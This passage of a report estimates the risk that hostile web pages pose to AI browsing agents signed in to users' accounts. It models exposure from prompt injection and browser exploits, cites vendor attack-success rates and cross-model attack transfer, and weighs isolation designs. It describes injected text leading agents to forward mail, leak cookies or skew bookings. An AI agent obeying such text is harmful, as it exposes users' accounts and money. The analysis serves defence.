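In May, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but said it already knew of the problem. It planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), but some existing users could still use it in early November. Weizman says two other Claude features allow the same attack but has not yet published a test of them.

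### Has anyone lost money or data?

These disclosures report demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts and test machines, and none describes a user who lost money or data. The researchers who found the Dispatch flaw report no real attacks, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) lists only a proof of concept for the flaw in Browser Use. The live pages that tell agents to send money to a PayPal account are evidence that people have attempted such attacks, but they don't show whether any agent sent money.

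This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for drive-by downloads. A honeyclient could find a new program on the disk, and iVerify could estimate the number of hacked iPhones from their connections to a control server. An agent that forwards five emails leaves neither kind of trace. The mail provider sees the user's own session, the agent may delete the sent copies, and the hostile page may look harmless when an investigator opens it. A victim who later discovers an account takeover may never connect it with a hotel search the agent ran.

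There are also reasons to think real losses are rare. Most injections on the web are crude, and criminals can already use methods such as ClickFix against many more people. The newest models are also harder to trick. In Anthropic's current test, which uses attacks from professional testers, injections that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without additional safeguards. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in situations that Anthropic considers low-severity. These results cover only text in web content, so they don't measure the danger from flaws like ShadowPrompt, where the command appears to come from the user.

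The companies that run the agents can best count real cases. Anthropic says some of the attacks it trains its models against come from "real-world monitoring", which suggests it has seen attempts on actual users. It doesn't say how many or whether any succeeded.

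## How large is the exposure of an agent that browses with real credentials?

Nobody has counted the signed-in agents that hostile pages have robbed, so an estimate has to start from the steps of an attack. Four things must happen on the same visit, and each has its own probability:

- *a* is the share of visited pages that carry an attack.
- *s* is the chance that such a page shows the attack to this visitor.
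- *w* is the chance that the attack, once shown, works on this browser or model.
- *r* is the chance that a working attack reaches the user's accounts.

The risk per visit is *p* = *a* × *s* × *w* × *r*. The exposure is the expected number of successful attacks, which is *Np* over *N* visits. The chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, because (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that every visit passes without one. When *Np* is far below 1, the chance of at least one successful attack is almost equal to *Np*.

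Multiplying the four factors is exact only if they all describe the same agent and the same pages, but in practice they come from different studies. The formula for *N* visits also treats visits as independent, which is a poor assumption on the web.

The estimates below use 10,000 page visits, or about 27 a day for a year. In the simulated web of *AdvSim2Real* (2026), an agent limited to 12 actions per task took 7.41 on average to finish an unattacked task. Many actions are only clicks or typing within a page, so 10,000 visits would cover at least 1,350 tasks of that length. Comparing hotels takes more visits per task. Sakib and colleagues told a Browser Use agent to open ten pages on each website, and it opened 6.4 on average. At that rate, an agent checking six hotels' sites per search would reach 10,000 visits after about 260 searches.

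### A worked example from 2005

Microsoft's HoneyMonkey data can supply most of the values in the formula for an old browser. Wang, Beck and colleagues found exploits at 0.071% of popular URLs, so a browser making 10,000 visits to such URLs would open about 7.1 pages with exploits. All of them would compromise an unpatched Internet Explorer, since the researchers counted only attacks that had succeeded against that browser. For other machines, the 7.1 can be multiplied by the share of the team's 752 known exploit URLs that still worked on them.

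| Windows XP machine | URLs that worked, of 752 | Expected infections in 10,000 visits | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpatched | All | 7.1 | 99.9% |
| Patched up to early 2005 | 17 (2.3%) | 0.16 | 15% |
| Fully patched, May/June 2005 | 0 (below 0.4% by the rule of three) | At most 0.03 | At most 3% |
| Fully patched, during the July zero-day | 26 (3.5%) | 0.25 | 22% |

This calculation combines the 0.071% from a sample of popular pages with the 752 URLs from a search for suspicious ones, and only 17 sites appeared in both samples. The exploits on popular pages were also older. The number of popular-list URLs that infected the newer Windows service pack was 13% of the number that infected the older one, compared with 30% for the suspicious list. The figures for patched machines are therefore probably too high.

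It also treats the URLs as independent, although 25 of the 26 that started using the zero-day sent visitors to the same supplier. Counting the 288 sites instead of the 752 URLs would raise the limit for a fully patched machine from 0.03 to 0.07, and counting suppliers would raise it further.

The last row's figure of 0.25 infections applies only if all 10,000 visits fall within the days when attackers were using the zero-day. If the visits were spread evenly over a year and the attacks lasted a week, the attacks would add about 0.005 infections.

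### Prompt injection: three cases

Most published risk figures for agents are estimates of *w* alone. For example, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77%, depending on the model, for instructions hidden in emails, webpages and other material. The article warns that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the probability of a breach. Estimating that probability also requires the other three factors.

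The table gives a low, middle and high value for each. The last row is the expected number of successes among a million agents that each make 10,000 visits.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, pages that attack | 1 in 8 million (measured) | 1.3 in a million (inferred) | 80 in a million (assumed) |
| *s*, attack shown | 2% (measured) | 53% (measured in test tasks) | 100% (assumed) |
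| *w*, model obeys | 0.09% (measured) | 2.6% (measured) | 31.5% (measured) |
| *r*, accounts reached | 10% (assumed) | 57% (inferred) | 100% (assumed) |
| Successes per million agents | 0.002 | 105 | 252,000 |

The low value of *a* includes only the pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands or requests for secrets. The middle value adds every page whose purpose was unclear. The high value is ten times the rate they found for all injections, to allow for other wordings, other languages, pages shown only to agents, and growth.

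The low value of *s* describes an agent that works from screenshots, since only 222 of the 11,722 affected pages displayed the text to a visitor. The middle value comes from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), which planted injections in agents' tasks and found that the agent read them in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. The behaviour that the injection was meant to cause appeared in 20.4% of the runs where the agent had read it, and in 0.2% of those where it had not.

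A test that divides successes by all runs already includes the chance that the agent missed the text, so multiplying its success rate by *s* would count that chance twice. The values of *w* in the table avoid this because Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always encounters the attack. The low value comes from Claude Fable 5 with safeguards on, where one attempt in 1,100 succeeded. The middle value comes from Fable 5.1 without safeguards, a setting that Anthropic's own product doesn't offer. The high value comes from Anthropic's July test of the older Opus 4.8 without safeguards. It is still realistic for agents that developers assemble themselves, since Wu and colleagues measured rates of 35% to 41% for Browser Use.

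The middle value of *r*, four out of seven (57%), comes from the University of Washington's test of browsers with built-in agents. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) dates those tests to late January and early February, so some of the products may have changed. The figure is a share of products rather than a chance per attack, and the true value for any one browser is probably close to either 0 or 1.

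### Browser exploits: three cases

Measurements are scarcer for exploits, and assumptions have to fill most of the table.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, pages that attack | 1 in 100 million (assumed) | 1 in a million (assumed) | 1 in 13,000 (inferred from 2012 data) |
| *s*, attack shown | 10% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| *w*, exploit runs | 0.4% (inferred from 2005 data) | 2.3% (inferred from 2005 data) | 50% (assumed) |
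| *r*, accounts reached | 10% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Successes per million agents | 0.004 | 58 | 385,000 |

In the low case, the agent runs an up-to-date Chrome, and attackers save their exploits for chosen people, as the owners of the Coruna kit did at first. In the middle case, the browser is some months out of date, and its sandbox stops half the exploits that run. In the high case, the agent runs an old browser version without a sandbox, and exploit kits are as common as they were on the popular sites that Royal studied in 2012, but with exploits for recent browsers.

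Exploits are no longer scarce enough to rule out the high case. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Its predecessor scored 78.5%. On a second test, ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time. These scores are more relevant to *a*, because more people have a reason to put exploits on pages when exploits are easier to make. They shouldn't be used as *w*, because an exploit that works in the laboratory can still fail on the software version that a particular visitor runs.

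### How believable are the results?

In the middle cases, about one in 9,500 heavily used agents is hit by a successful injection in a year, and about one in 17,000 by a successful exploit. Together, that is about 160 victims per million agents. No victim has been publicly confirmed, but that is compatible with this estimate because such thefts are hard to trace.

If the 3 million users of Anthropic's Chrome extension had faced the high case for injection, with only 1,000 visits each, about 75,000 of them would have been victims. Mail providers and banks would very likely have noticed. The high cases are therefore better read as what could happen if criminals seriously pursued these attacks against weakly protected agents.

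The low results are too small to take literally. They come from multiplying four favourable numbers together, and when the result is one success in hundreds of millions of agent-years, the risks the formula leaves out will be larger than the risk it calculates. One more flaw like ShadowPrompt in a popular product would add more risk than everything in the low columns.

### Which input moves the answer most?

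Changing one input at a time, with the other three at their middle values, gives these ranges of successes per million agents:

| Input changed | Injection (middle 105) | Exploits (middle 58) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, pages that attack | 10 to 6,400 | 0.6 to 4,400 |
| *s*, attack shown | 4 to 200 | 12 to 115 |
| *w*, attack works | 4 to 1,250 | 10 to 1,250 |
| *r*, accounts reached | 18 to 180 | 12 to 115 |

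Prevalence has the widest range for both injection and exploits. The range is wider for exploits, whose prevalence nobody has measured recently. For injection, most of the uncertainty is about how much a search for known phrases misses. Growth matters less so far. If malicious injections had kept growing from October 2025 until now at the rate Google saw, 32% over three months, the middle case would rise from 105 to about 380. Google's figure excludes most social media, though, and Google's researchers expect both the number and the quality of attacks to increase.

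An agent's maker can't control what is on the web, but it chooses the model and its safeguards. In Anthropic's July tests without safeguards, the attack success rate ranged from 0.93% for Sonnet 5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, a 34-fold difference between models from the same company. Newer or more capable models aren't reliably safer, since the rate for Mythos 5 was 29.7%.

The value of *w* also depends on the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker for tests in coding environments, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports that attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 2.68% of the time with the first version and 90.93% with the second, on the same 40 scenarios. With detection of injected text switched on, the rates were 0.39% and 18.21%. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on the scenarios used in the test, which few criminals could do, and an agent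 in a browser may respond differently. Still, such a large increase against an unchanged model suggests that the middle value of 2.6% reflects the strength of today's attackers as much as the model's resistance.

### Known sites, search results and links from strangers

The cases above treat all 10,000 visits as if they came from open search. But an agent makes at least three kinds of visits, and *a* differs greatly between them.

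Known sites are those the user has chosen, such as the travel site and the mail provider. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp increase beyond the top 100,000, but shopping sites and job boards had raised rates even near the top. On a well-run site, the danger comes mostly from what other people post, and only about one page in nine million had an injection in a user's post. But *r* is close to 1 on such a site, because the agent is already signed in and an attack doesn't need to move to another site.

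An agent that searches the open web visits pages by strangers whom neither it nor the user has reason to trust, but who didn't single it out either. The middle case fits these visits best.

When an attacker supplies the address, for instance in an email, *a* and *s* are both 1. Only *w* and *r* are left.

| Kind of visit | Successful injections expected per million visits |
| --- | --- |
| Known site | 0.0015 |
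| Open search | 0.01 |
| Address supplied by an attacker | 15,000 |

All three rows use the middle values of *w*, and the first two also use the middle value of *s*. The gap between the rows matters more than the exact numbers. One visit to an attacker's link carries as much risk as about 1.4 million visits from open search, which would take an agent 144 years at 10,000 pages a year. If an agent opened 7,000 pages on known sites, 2,999 from searches and one from an attacker's email, that one page would account for more than 99% of its exposure to injection.

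Even the figure in the last row may be too low, because it assumes the attacker sends a page at random. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of pages that lure agents into a false login process, argues that per-task success rates don't fully capture this danger, since an agent may behave differently on another task or run. It therefore also reports a page exploitability rate, the share of pages on which at least one attack succeeds within a fixed number of runs.

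In Anthropic's September results, ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios produced 29 successes against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, all in ten of the scenarios. So 2.6% of attempts succeeded, but 9.1% of scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 23% of scenarios would have had at least one. Within the ten vulnerable scenarios, 29% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who has already found such a vulnerability by testing on a private copy of the agent should expect a similar rate, and would need only two or three visits for an even chance of success.

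With safeguards on, none of the 110 scenarios failed. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate for scenarios of that kind is about 2.7%. It would be wrong to calculate the limit from the 1,100 attempts, which would give 0.27%, because the outcomes of attempts within a scenario are clearly correlated.

### When every agent is the same

An average does not show how much a company that runs many copies of one agent could lose. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 identical agents, and the probability *w* that each one obeys is 2.64%. The expected number that obey is about 26 whether or not their responses are correlated, but the distribution of losses depends on that correlation.

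| If the attack works on | What happens to the 1,000 agents |
| --- | --- |
| Each agent independently | Almost certainly between 10 and 45 obey |
| All or none | A 97.4% chance that none obey, and a 2.6% chance that all do |
| About 29% of agents if there is a weakness, otherwise none | A 91% chance that none obey, and a 9% chance that about 290 do |

The third row follows the pattern in Anthropic's September results and is probably the most realistic for prompt injection, because models answer with some randomness and identical agents can respond differently to the same text. Anthropic describes the danger more starkly, as one email that compromises every agent that summarises it. The second row is more realistic for browser exploits, because a reliable exploit for one browser build works on every machine running it.

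Clustering also makes a record without incidents less reassuring. The 160 victims per million agents in the two middle cases could be 160 separate people every year, or one incident with 16,000 victims every hundred years. In the second case, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no victims in the first five years, and a company that judged its risk by those years would estimate it at zero. For a fleet, the size of the worst plausible incident is therefore as important as the average number of victims.

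Using different products gives limited protection, because an attack developed against the best-defended agent will often work on others with little extra effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on stronger ones. Outside the competition, LayerX's game made all six products it was tried on leak data, according to Horne.

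Agents can also share weaknesses through hidden common parts. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1 on a sensitive subject, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that 20 of the 29 successful browser attacks had actually worked on Opus 4.8. Two products with different names may be vulnerable to the same attack because both pass some requests to the same model or are built on the same version of Chromium. The one advantage of this similarity is that a single fix can protect the whole fleet.

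### Does prevalence matter if attackers choose their victims?

One could object that the calculation should not start from the prevalence of malicious pages, because prevalence does not measure the risk from a criminal who picks a victim and sends a link.

The objection is right about *a*, so links from attackers need their own row, but the rest of the formula is still useful. For targeted attacks, exposure is the number of hostile links the agent opens in a year, multiplied by *w* and *r*. With the middle values, this equals the risk from open search if one agent in 144 opens one such link a year. Above that rate, targeted attacks are the larger risk.

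It is unknown how many phishing messages are written for agents, but the threshold is only one every 144 years. Sending email costs almost nothing, and people receive phishing messages far more often than that. Once criminals routinely write them for agents, the share of hostile pages on the open web will hardly affect the total exposure of an agent that reads mail and follows its links. For an agent that starts only from searches or addresses the user types, that share is still the right place to begin.

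### Do agents meet fewer hostile pages than people?

Agents mostly do errands, and few people would send one to look for pirated films. Subject mattered in the Honeynet Project's crawl, where adult pages attacked about 14 times as often as news pages. Visiting mostly hotel and airline sites could reasonably lower *a* by a factor of ten compared with everything people look at.

Sakib and colleagues compared two agents with 26 people who visited some of the same pages, and found that the agents encountered more trackers. The agents loaded code from 82% to 87% of the tracking companies that the people had encountered, and about half of what the agents loaded didn't appear in the people's visits. Most of the difference seems to come from the agents staying longer on each page. The Browser Use agent encountered 1.71 times as many trackers as the people did, but 0.95 times as many when the researchers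 counted only the length of time the person had stayed. The same limit reduced the other agent's ratio from 1.76 to 1.28.

Trackers aren't attacks, and the study had only 26 participants, who knew that researchers were recording them. But malicious advertisements arrive by the same channels as trackers, so the extra third-party code probably raises an agent's risk per page a little. Only a much larger effect would cancel the benefit of keeping to dull subjects. People aren't a useful comparison for injection, because text that takes over an agent does nothing to a person who reads it.

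Together, the two adjustments, a tenfold reduction for subject and a doubling for extra code, would lower the middle estimate for injection from 105 successes per million agents to about 20. That is well within the range already allowed by uncertainty about prevalence, and a single link from an attacker would still pose more risk than a lifetime of such browsing.

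## What did it cost to contain hostile pages, and what does it cost now?

One way to limit the harm from a hostile page is to open it in a virtual machine and delete the machine afterwards. The crawler teams did this with pages that attacked them, and published how much machine time it took. They spent most of that time waiting for attacks and scanning for their effects. Creating a clean machine took only a second or two even in 2005, so an agent's operator could reasonably do it for every task. The bigger inconvenience would be to the user, because a new machine isn't signed in to anything.

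### Two minutes per page

Wang, Beck and colleagues ran Microsoft's HoneyMonkey on 20 computers with one virtual machine each. They settled on a two-minute wait after many experiments. If the wait was too short, or too many browsers slowed each other down, some hostile pages didn't carry out a detectable attack in time.

At two minutes per URL, a machine can open at most 720 URLs a day. Each HoneyMonkey machine opened 500 to 700 a day when it opened them one at a time, so restarts and other overheads added 3 to 53 seconds per URL. At that rate, the 20 computers would have needed 71 to 100 days to open the million popular URLs.

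Opening up to ten URLs at once in the same virtual machine raised the rate to 3,000 to 4,000 a day, enough to finish the million in 13 to 17 days. The team later reached 8,000 a day. Ten browsers that each wait two minutes per page can load at most 7,200 pages a day, so by then the team must have shortened the wait or opened more pages at once.

The drawback of a batch is that after every alarm HoneyMonkey had to reopen all ten pages separately. If a share *p* of URLs attack independently and each batch contains *n* of them, the average number of two-minute sessions per URL is 1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The first term is the URL's share of the batch, and the rest is the chance that the batch raises an alarm and the URL needs a session of its own. For batches of ten, the formula gives these savings:

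| Share of URLs that attack | Sessions per URL | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.071% (Microsoft's popular list) | 0.11 | 9.3-fold |
| 1.28% (Microsoft's suspicious list) | 0.22 | 4.5-fold |
| 10% (as in Google's filtered sample) | 0.75 | 1.3-fold |

Batching therefore works well on ordinary pages but barely helps on a list of likely attackers. Microsoft's actual gain was four- to eightfold, because ten browsers on one machine also compete for its processor.

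### How the Washington team reached 14,769 pages a day

Moshchuk and colleagues needed far less time per page. Restarting the browser and loading a page with its pop-ups took 6.3 seconds on average. About 5% of pages raised an alarm, and each of those needed an anti-spyware scan that took another 108 seconds. The average was therefore 6.3 + 0.05 × 108 = 11.7 seconds per page. Each processor could run two virtual machines without slowing down, so it handled 2 × 86,400 / 11.7, or about 14,769 pages a day. The cluster had 20 processors, enough to test all 45,000 URLs in under four hours.

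Much of the difference from HoneyMonkey comes from the sped-up clock in the Washington team's virtual machines, which shortened the wait for delayed attacks. But the crawler could then miss attacks with a much longer delay, including some that HoneyMonkey would have caught in its two minutes. The scan ran on only one page in twenty but took 46% of the total time.

The team also reused each virtual machine until a page raised an alarm or the machine had opened 100 pages. With alarms on 5% of pages, a machine would last about 20 pages on average and reach 100 less than 1% of the time. Creating a clean machine took one to two seconds, so using a new one for every page would have added only 9% to 17% to the 11.7 seconds.

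### Filtering pages before opening them

Checking a page takes the least computing power when the page isn't opened in a browser. Google's malware scanners relied on a filter that worked this way in 2007, but Google published few details of it. *Prophiler* (2011), by Canali, Cova and colleagues, described one that others could build.

Prophiler reads a page's HTML, scripts and address without running anything. It computes 77 features, such as the number of tiny or hidden elements, tags where HTML doesn't allow them, long scrambled strings, and how recently the domain was registered. Separate classifiers evaluate the HTML, the scripts and the address, and a page goes on to the slow analysis if any classifier flags it as suspicious. One eight-core server could check 320,000 pages a day.

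Over 60 days, Prophiler checked 18.9 million pages and passed on 14.3% of them to Wepawet, the team's tool for detecting malicious JavaScript. That saved more than 400 days of Wepawet's processing time. About 96% of the pages it passed on were harmless, but analyzing them took only machine time.

Discarding a malicious page is a worse mistake for the filter to make, because nothing examines the page again. Canali and colleagues ran Wepawet on a random 1% of the discarded pages (162,315 pages) and found three malicious ones. That scales up to about 300 missed pages, compared with about 118,000 that Wepawet confirmed as malicious. With only three cases, the estimate is imprecise, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 900. Neither figure includes malicious pages that Wepawet failed to detect.

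An agent could use such a filter to decide which pages need a slower check, but the filter would have to look for different features. Prophiler's features describe exploit code, and a paragraph addressed to AI assistants has none of them. A missed page would also matter more. For a crawler, it made the count of malicious pages slightly too low, but an agent would open the page with access to the user's accounts.

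### SpyProxy: checking pages while the user waits

Crawlers could check pages slowly because no user was waiting to read them. *SpyProxy* (Moshchuk, Bragin and colleagues, 2007) applied the Washington crawler's method to pages as users requested them. The system first checked each page for active content. If it found any, it opened the page in a browser inside a virtual machine and monitored for forbidden changes, such as new processes. It sent the page to the user's browser only if none occurred.

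The simplest version of SpyProxy was slow because the user saw nothing until the virtual machine had finished with the whole page. The most useful improvement was releasing the page in pieces. As soon as the virtual machine had displayed an image or another embedded object without triggering an alarm, SpyProxy sent the user that object and the text before it. It also stored the results for pages it had already checked, kept a browser running in each virtual machine, and reused a machine for up to 50 requests.

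The team timed 1,909 page requests over a simulated home broadband connection:

| Connection | Median time until the page began to appear |
| --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.2 seconds |
| SpyProxy with all improvements | 0.8 seconds |
| SpyProxy without them | 2.4 seconds |

The added 0.6 seconds would lengthen an agent's visit to a page by only about 2%, since the agent built on Browser Use typically spent 26.6 seconds on a page in the crawls by Sakib and colleagues.

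SpyProxy didn't need much hardware either. A page took 0.35 seconds of processor time on average, so one processor could check about 82,000 pages in an eight-hour working day, enough for about 820 people viewing 100 pages each. This is an estimate, since the team didn't test the system with that many users. SpyProxy could also skip the virtual machine for pages with no active content, which were 54.8% of the pages in its department's traffic. Few pages today lack active content, so checking them would take more work.

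The method has a weakness that faster hardware can't fix. SpyProxy runs the page in a virtual machine, then the user's browser runs it again, and the page may behave differently the second time. If a script attacks at random on half of its runs, there is a one-in-four chance that it does nothing in the virtual machine and then attacks the user. Without SpyProxy the chance would be one in two, so SpyProxy would stop only half of the attacks. Moshchuk and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation, although none of the 100 malicious pages they tested got past SpyProxy.

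Previewing a page for an agent is also difficult when the page requires a login. If the test browser doesn't have the user's cookies, the mail provider will send it a login page instead of the inbox. If it does have them, an attack that compromises the test machine could also reach the user's session.

### What Chrome's own protections cost

Site isolation uses more memory because each extra process has some overhead, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*. Google measured the effect on desktop users in October 2018. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and the median memory use of the whole browser rose from 610 to 685 megabytes, or 12%. Pages began to appear at most about 2% later. The delay was small partly because Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the website to respond. An operator with 1,000 such browsers would need roughly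 75 gigabytes of extra memory, though this figure may be different now because pages have changed since 2018.

Operators can also switch off parts of Chrome that attackers often exploit. One is the just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into fast machine code as the page runs. Li and Wang of Tencent calculate that about 23% of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 involved this compiler and another 16% involved 3D graphics and the graphics processor. Turning off the compiler and these graphics features would remove nearly 40% of the flaws, although attackers don't use all flaws equally.

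How much this slows the browser depends on the page. V8's developers, in *JIT-less V8* (2019), compared Chrome's JavaScript engine with and without the ability to create machine code as it runs:

| Test | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| Speedometer 2.0, which imitates a typical web application | About 40% |
| Web Tooling Benchmark, a set of JavaScript developer tools | 80% |
| Simulated session in a YouTube app | 6% |

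About half of the Speedometer loss came from a slow substitute for one component, and the developers expected that substitute to improve. An operator can also turn off only the optimising part of the compiler. One user in the forum discussion *Brave V8 optimizer* reported that this lowered a Speedometer 3.0 score from about 30 to 25, but that is a single result from one computer.

An agent can tolerate slower scripts because it spends much of its time waiting for the model. Many compilers of this kind also translate only code that runs often, as Malwarebytes' *Edge’s Super Duper Secure Mode benchmarked* explains, and a hotel's page open for half a minute may not have much of that code. The greater risk is that some sites won't work. When V8's mode without the compiler came out, it didn't support WebAssembly, a format for fast programs in web pages. A hotel site's map may also need 3D graphics.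 Missing features could also make the agent easier for a hostile site to recognise.

### Filtering the browser's system calls

Li and Wang designed their own tool, SEChrome, on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes take over the browser anyway. A program must make a system call to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. SEChrome wraps around Chrome, checks these calls against a list of what the browser needs, and blocks access to any file or program that isn't on the list.

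SEChrome can do this in two ways. With seccomp, the kernel checks each call itself, which is fast. But SEChrome's version needs a powerful administrative permission inside the container, which some hosting services don't grant. With ptrace, Linux pauses the browser at each call so that a separate program can inspect it. This needs no special permission and allows more detailed checks, but the pauses make each call much slower. ImperialViolet's *Sandboxing on Linux* (2008) measured one very simple call at 128 nanoseconds normally and 13,800 under ptrace. At that speed, a browser making 10,000 calls a second would spend about 14% of a processor's time on them.

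Li and Wang measured the overhead on Chrome 143 with three standard tests:

| Test | Overhead with seccomp | Overhead with ptrace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speedometer (general performance) | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| MotionMark (graphics) | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JetStream (JavaScript and WebAssembly) | 1.82% | 11.31% |

Li and Wang also report tests on older versions of Chrome with five known flaws, dating from 2021 to 2024. Three of the flaws let an attacker run commands, and SEChrome blocked every command that wasn't on its list. The fourth let a page read files, and SEChrome limited it to harmless files. The fifth was in the optimising compiler, which Li and Wang had switched off, so that test shows the value of removing the compiler but provides no evidence about the filter.

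In all five tests, the tool's own developers measured whether an attacker could get from the browser to the rest of the server. An attacker who wants the agent's session cookies may not need to leave the browser, because the browser must be able to read them.

### Why an agent can't share a machine as cheaply

The crawlers could open many pages in one machine because it held no secrets. If one page in a HoneyMonkey batch of ten attacked, it could not steal account data belonging to the other nine sites. The hotel agent might open the travel site, the inbox and an unknown blog in one browser. If an alarm went off, retesting could identify the blog as the attacker, but by then its code might have copied the cookies for the travel and email accounts.

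An undetected attack is also worse for an agent than for a crawler. Code that stays in a reused machine can distort a crawler's later results, but in an agent's machine it can still be there when the user's next task begins. Li and Wang therefore recommend a separate browser for each task, which the operator destroys when the task ends. If that is too slow, they advise at least separating users from one another and separating tasks that need different levels of security.

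The machine time for this is cheap. If we assume a hosted browser costs 10 cents an hour and a task takes three minutes, each task costs half a cent. The 1,350 tasks in the exposure estimate's year of heavy use would cost $6.75. If each task needs a new machine that takes two seconds to start, as the slower ones did in 2005, the starts would add 45 minutes over the year, or less than eight cents.

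Signing in again is a much bigger burden. If each of those tasks uses two accounts and each sign-in takes 30 seconds, the user would spend 22.5 hours a year signing in. Few people would put up with that, especially if every login also requires a code from their phone. Replacing the machine once a week would cut the total to 52 minutes a year, but an attacker who got in on the first day could then stay for the other six days.

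The operator could instead save the cookies and load them into each new machine, so that the user seldom has to sign in, but each machine would then again contain cookies worth stealing. Discarding a machine also undoes less of the harm from an attack on an agent than it did for a crawler, because it removes the attacker's program but the attacker keeps any cookies already copied.

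## Which isolation designs protect the user's accounts?

Deleting the machine an agent browsed on doesn't recover cookies that were already stolen. Companies and researchers have proposed many other ways to protect the accounts an agent uses, but none of them alone blocks both malicious code and malicious instructions in a page's text while still letting the agent do tasks such as booking a room.

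Four attacks bring out the differences:

- A page exploit takes over the process that handles a hostile page but stays inside the browser sandbox.
- A sandbox escape gets out of that process and can reach whatever the browser can reach.
- Cross-site text appears on one site, such as the Lisbon blog, and tells the agent to misuse an account on another, such as the user's mail.
- Same-site text appears where the agent has to act, such as in a guest review on the travel site, and tells it to misuse the account there.

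Up-to-date desktop Chrome already confines an exploit to the hostile page's own site, so the designs differ mainly in how well they protect against sandbox escapes and hostile text that the agent reads.

### Virtual machines, local and remote

Running each task in a new virtual machine keeps malware off the user's computer, unless the attacker can exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software. It also stops malware from carrying over to the next task.

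A disposable machine doesn't protect cookies that the operator puts inside it. If a hotel's page carries a sandbox escape, the code can read the cookies for the user's mail and travel accounts and send them out within seconds, well before a three-minute task ends and the operator deletes the machine. Moving a session to another computer isn't hard. Before OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in August 2026, it promised export options for cookies and signed-in sessions where available, and it warned users in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to treat the files as sensitive.

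The virtual machine doesn't help at all against text, because the agent can obey the poisoned review without anything breaking out of the machine.

What the operator puts into the machine therefore matters more than how soon the operator deletes the machine. If it holds only the travel cookie, malicious code or text on a page can't reach the mail account through it. But without access to mail, the agent can no longer look up the conference dates.

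A remote browser runs on a provider's server, so the user has to sign in again there and the provider has to keep its customers' sessions separate. OpenAI has moved further towards this design. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* states that the product of that name is no longer available and directs users to the cloud browser or to ChatGPT Work, a service for longer tasks.

### Separate profiles and signed-out browsing

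A browser profile is a set of cookies, history and settings. If the agent has its own profile, text injected into a web page can't make it use an account that is signed in only on the user's ordinary profile. *Agentic Browser Security*, a review by the cloud security company Wiz of the defences in place at the end of 2025, reports that Brave gives its agent an isolated profile by default. The review advises people who try agents in other browsers to set up a profile that shares no credentials with their work email or bank.

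A separate browser profile is a much weaker barrier to malicious code than a virtual machine. The agent's profile and the user's ordinary profile belong to the same user on the same computer, so code that escapes the browser's sandbox can usually read the ordinary profile's files too.

An agent that browses signed out has no access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a mode in which the agent used no existing cookies. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, OpenAI's security chief recommended this mode for any task that needed no account, and advised using the signed-in mode only for well-defined actions on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart.

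A signed-out agent can compare hotels but can't read the user's mail or pay with the saved card. Injected text can still bias its recommendation, as the Costa Rican spa tried to do, or make it send out whatever the user typed into the request. Signed-out browsing protects the accounts from malicious code only if the browser runs on a separate machine, because code that escapes a sandbox on the user's own computer can reach the ordinary profile.

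Trail of Bits recommends this kind of separation as a short-term fix but acknowledges that it removes much of what makes these browsers attractive. As a compromise, it suggests that users sign in again inside the agent's browser when a task needs an account. This lets the agent do the task but puts that one account at risk again.

### Google's limits on where an agent can go

Google's design for agents in Chrome gives each task two sets of origins: read-only origins, whose pages the agent can read, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. A separate gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. It never receives web content, so a page can't directly influence which origins it adds.

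In the hotel example, the hotels' own sites and the blog would be read-only, and the travel site would be read-writable. If the user wanted the agent to find the conference dates, the mail site could also be read-only. The blog could still persuade the agent to look in the inbox, but the agent couldn't click "Send" there, and the travel site would be the only place it could type what it had read. Chrome also doesn't show the model frames from unlisted origins, so the model never sees an injected advertisement. The advertisement's code still runs in the browser, however, and the origin sets don't stop an exploit.

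Google also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to check each action. When the critic rejects an action, it gives the planning model feedback for trying another approach. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user. The critic would probably reject an attempt to forward mail during a hotel search. If a review steered the agent to the wrong room, the error would be harder to catch, because the user asked the agent to book a room.

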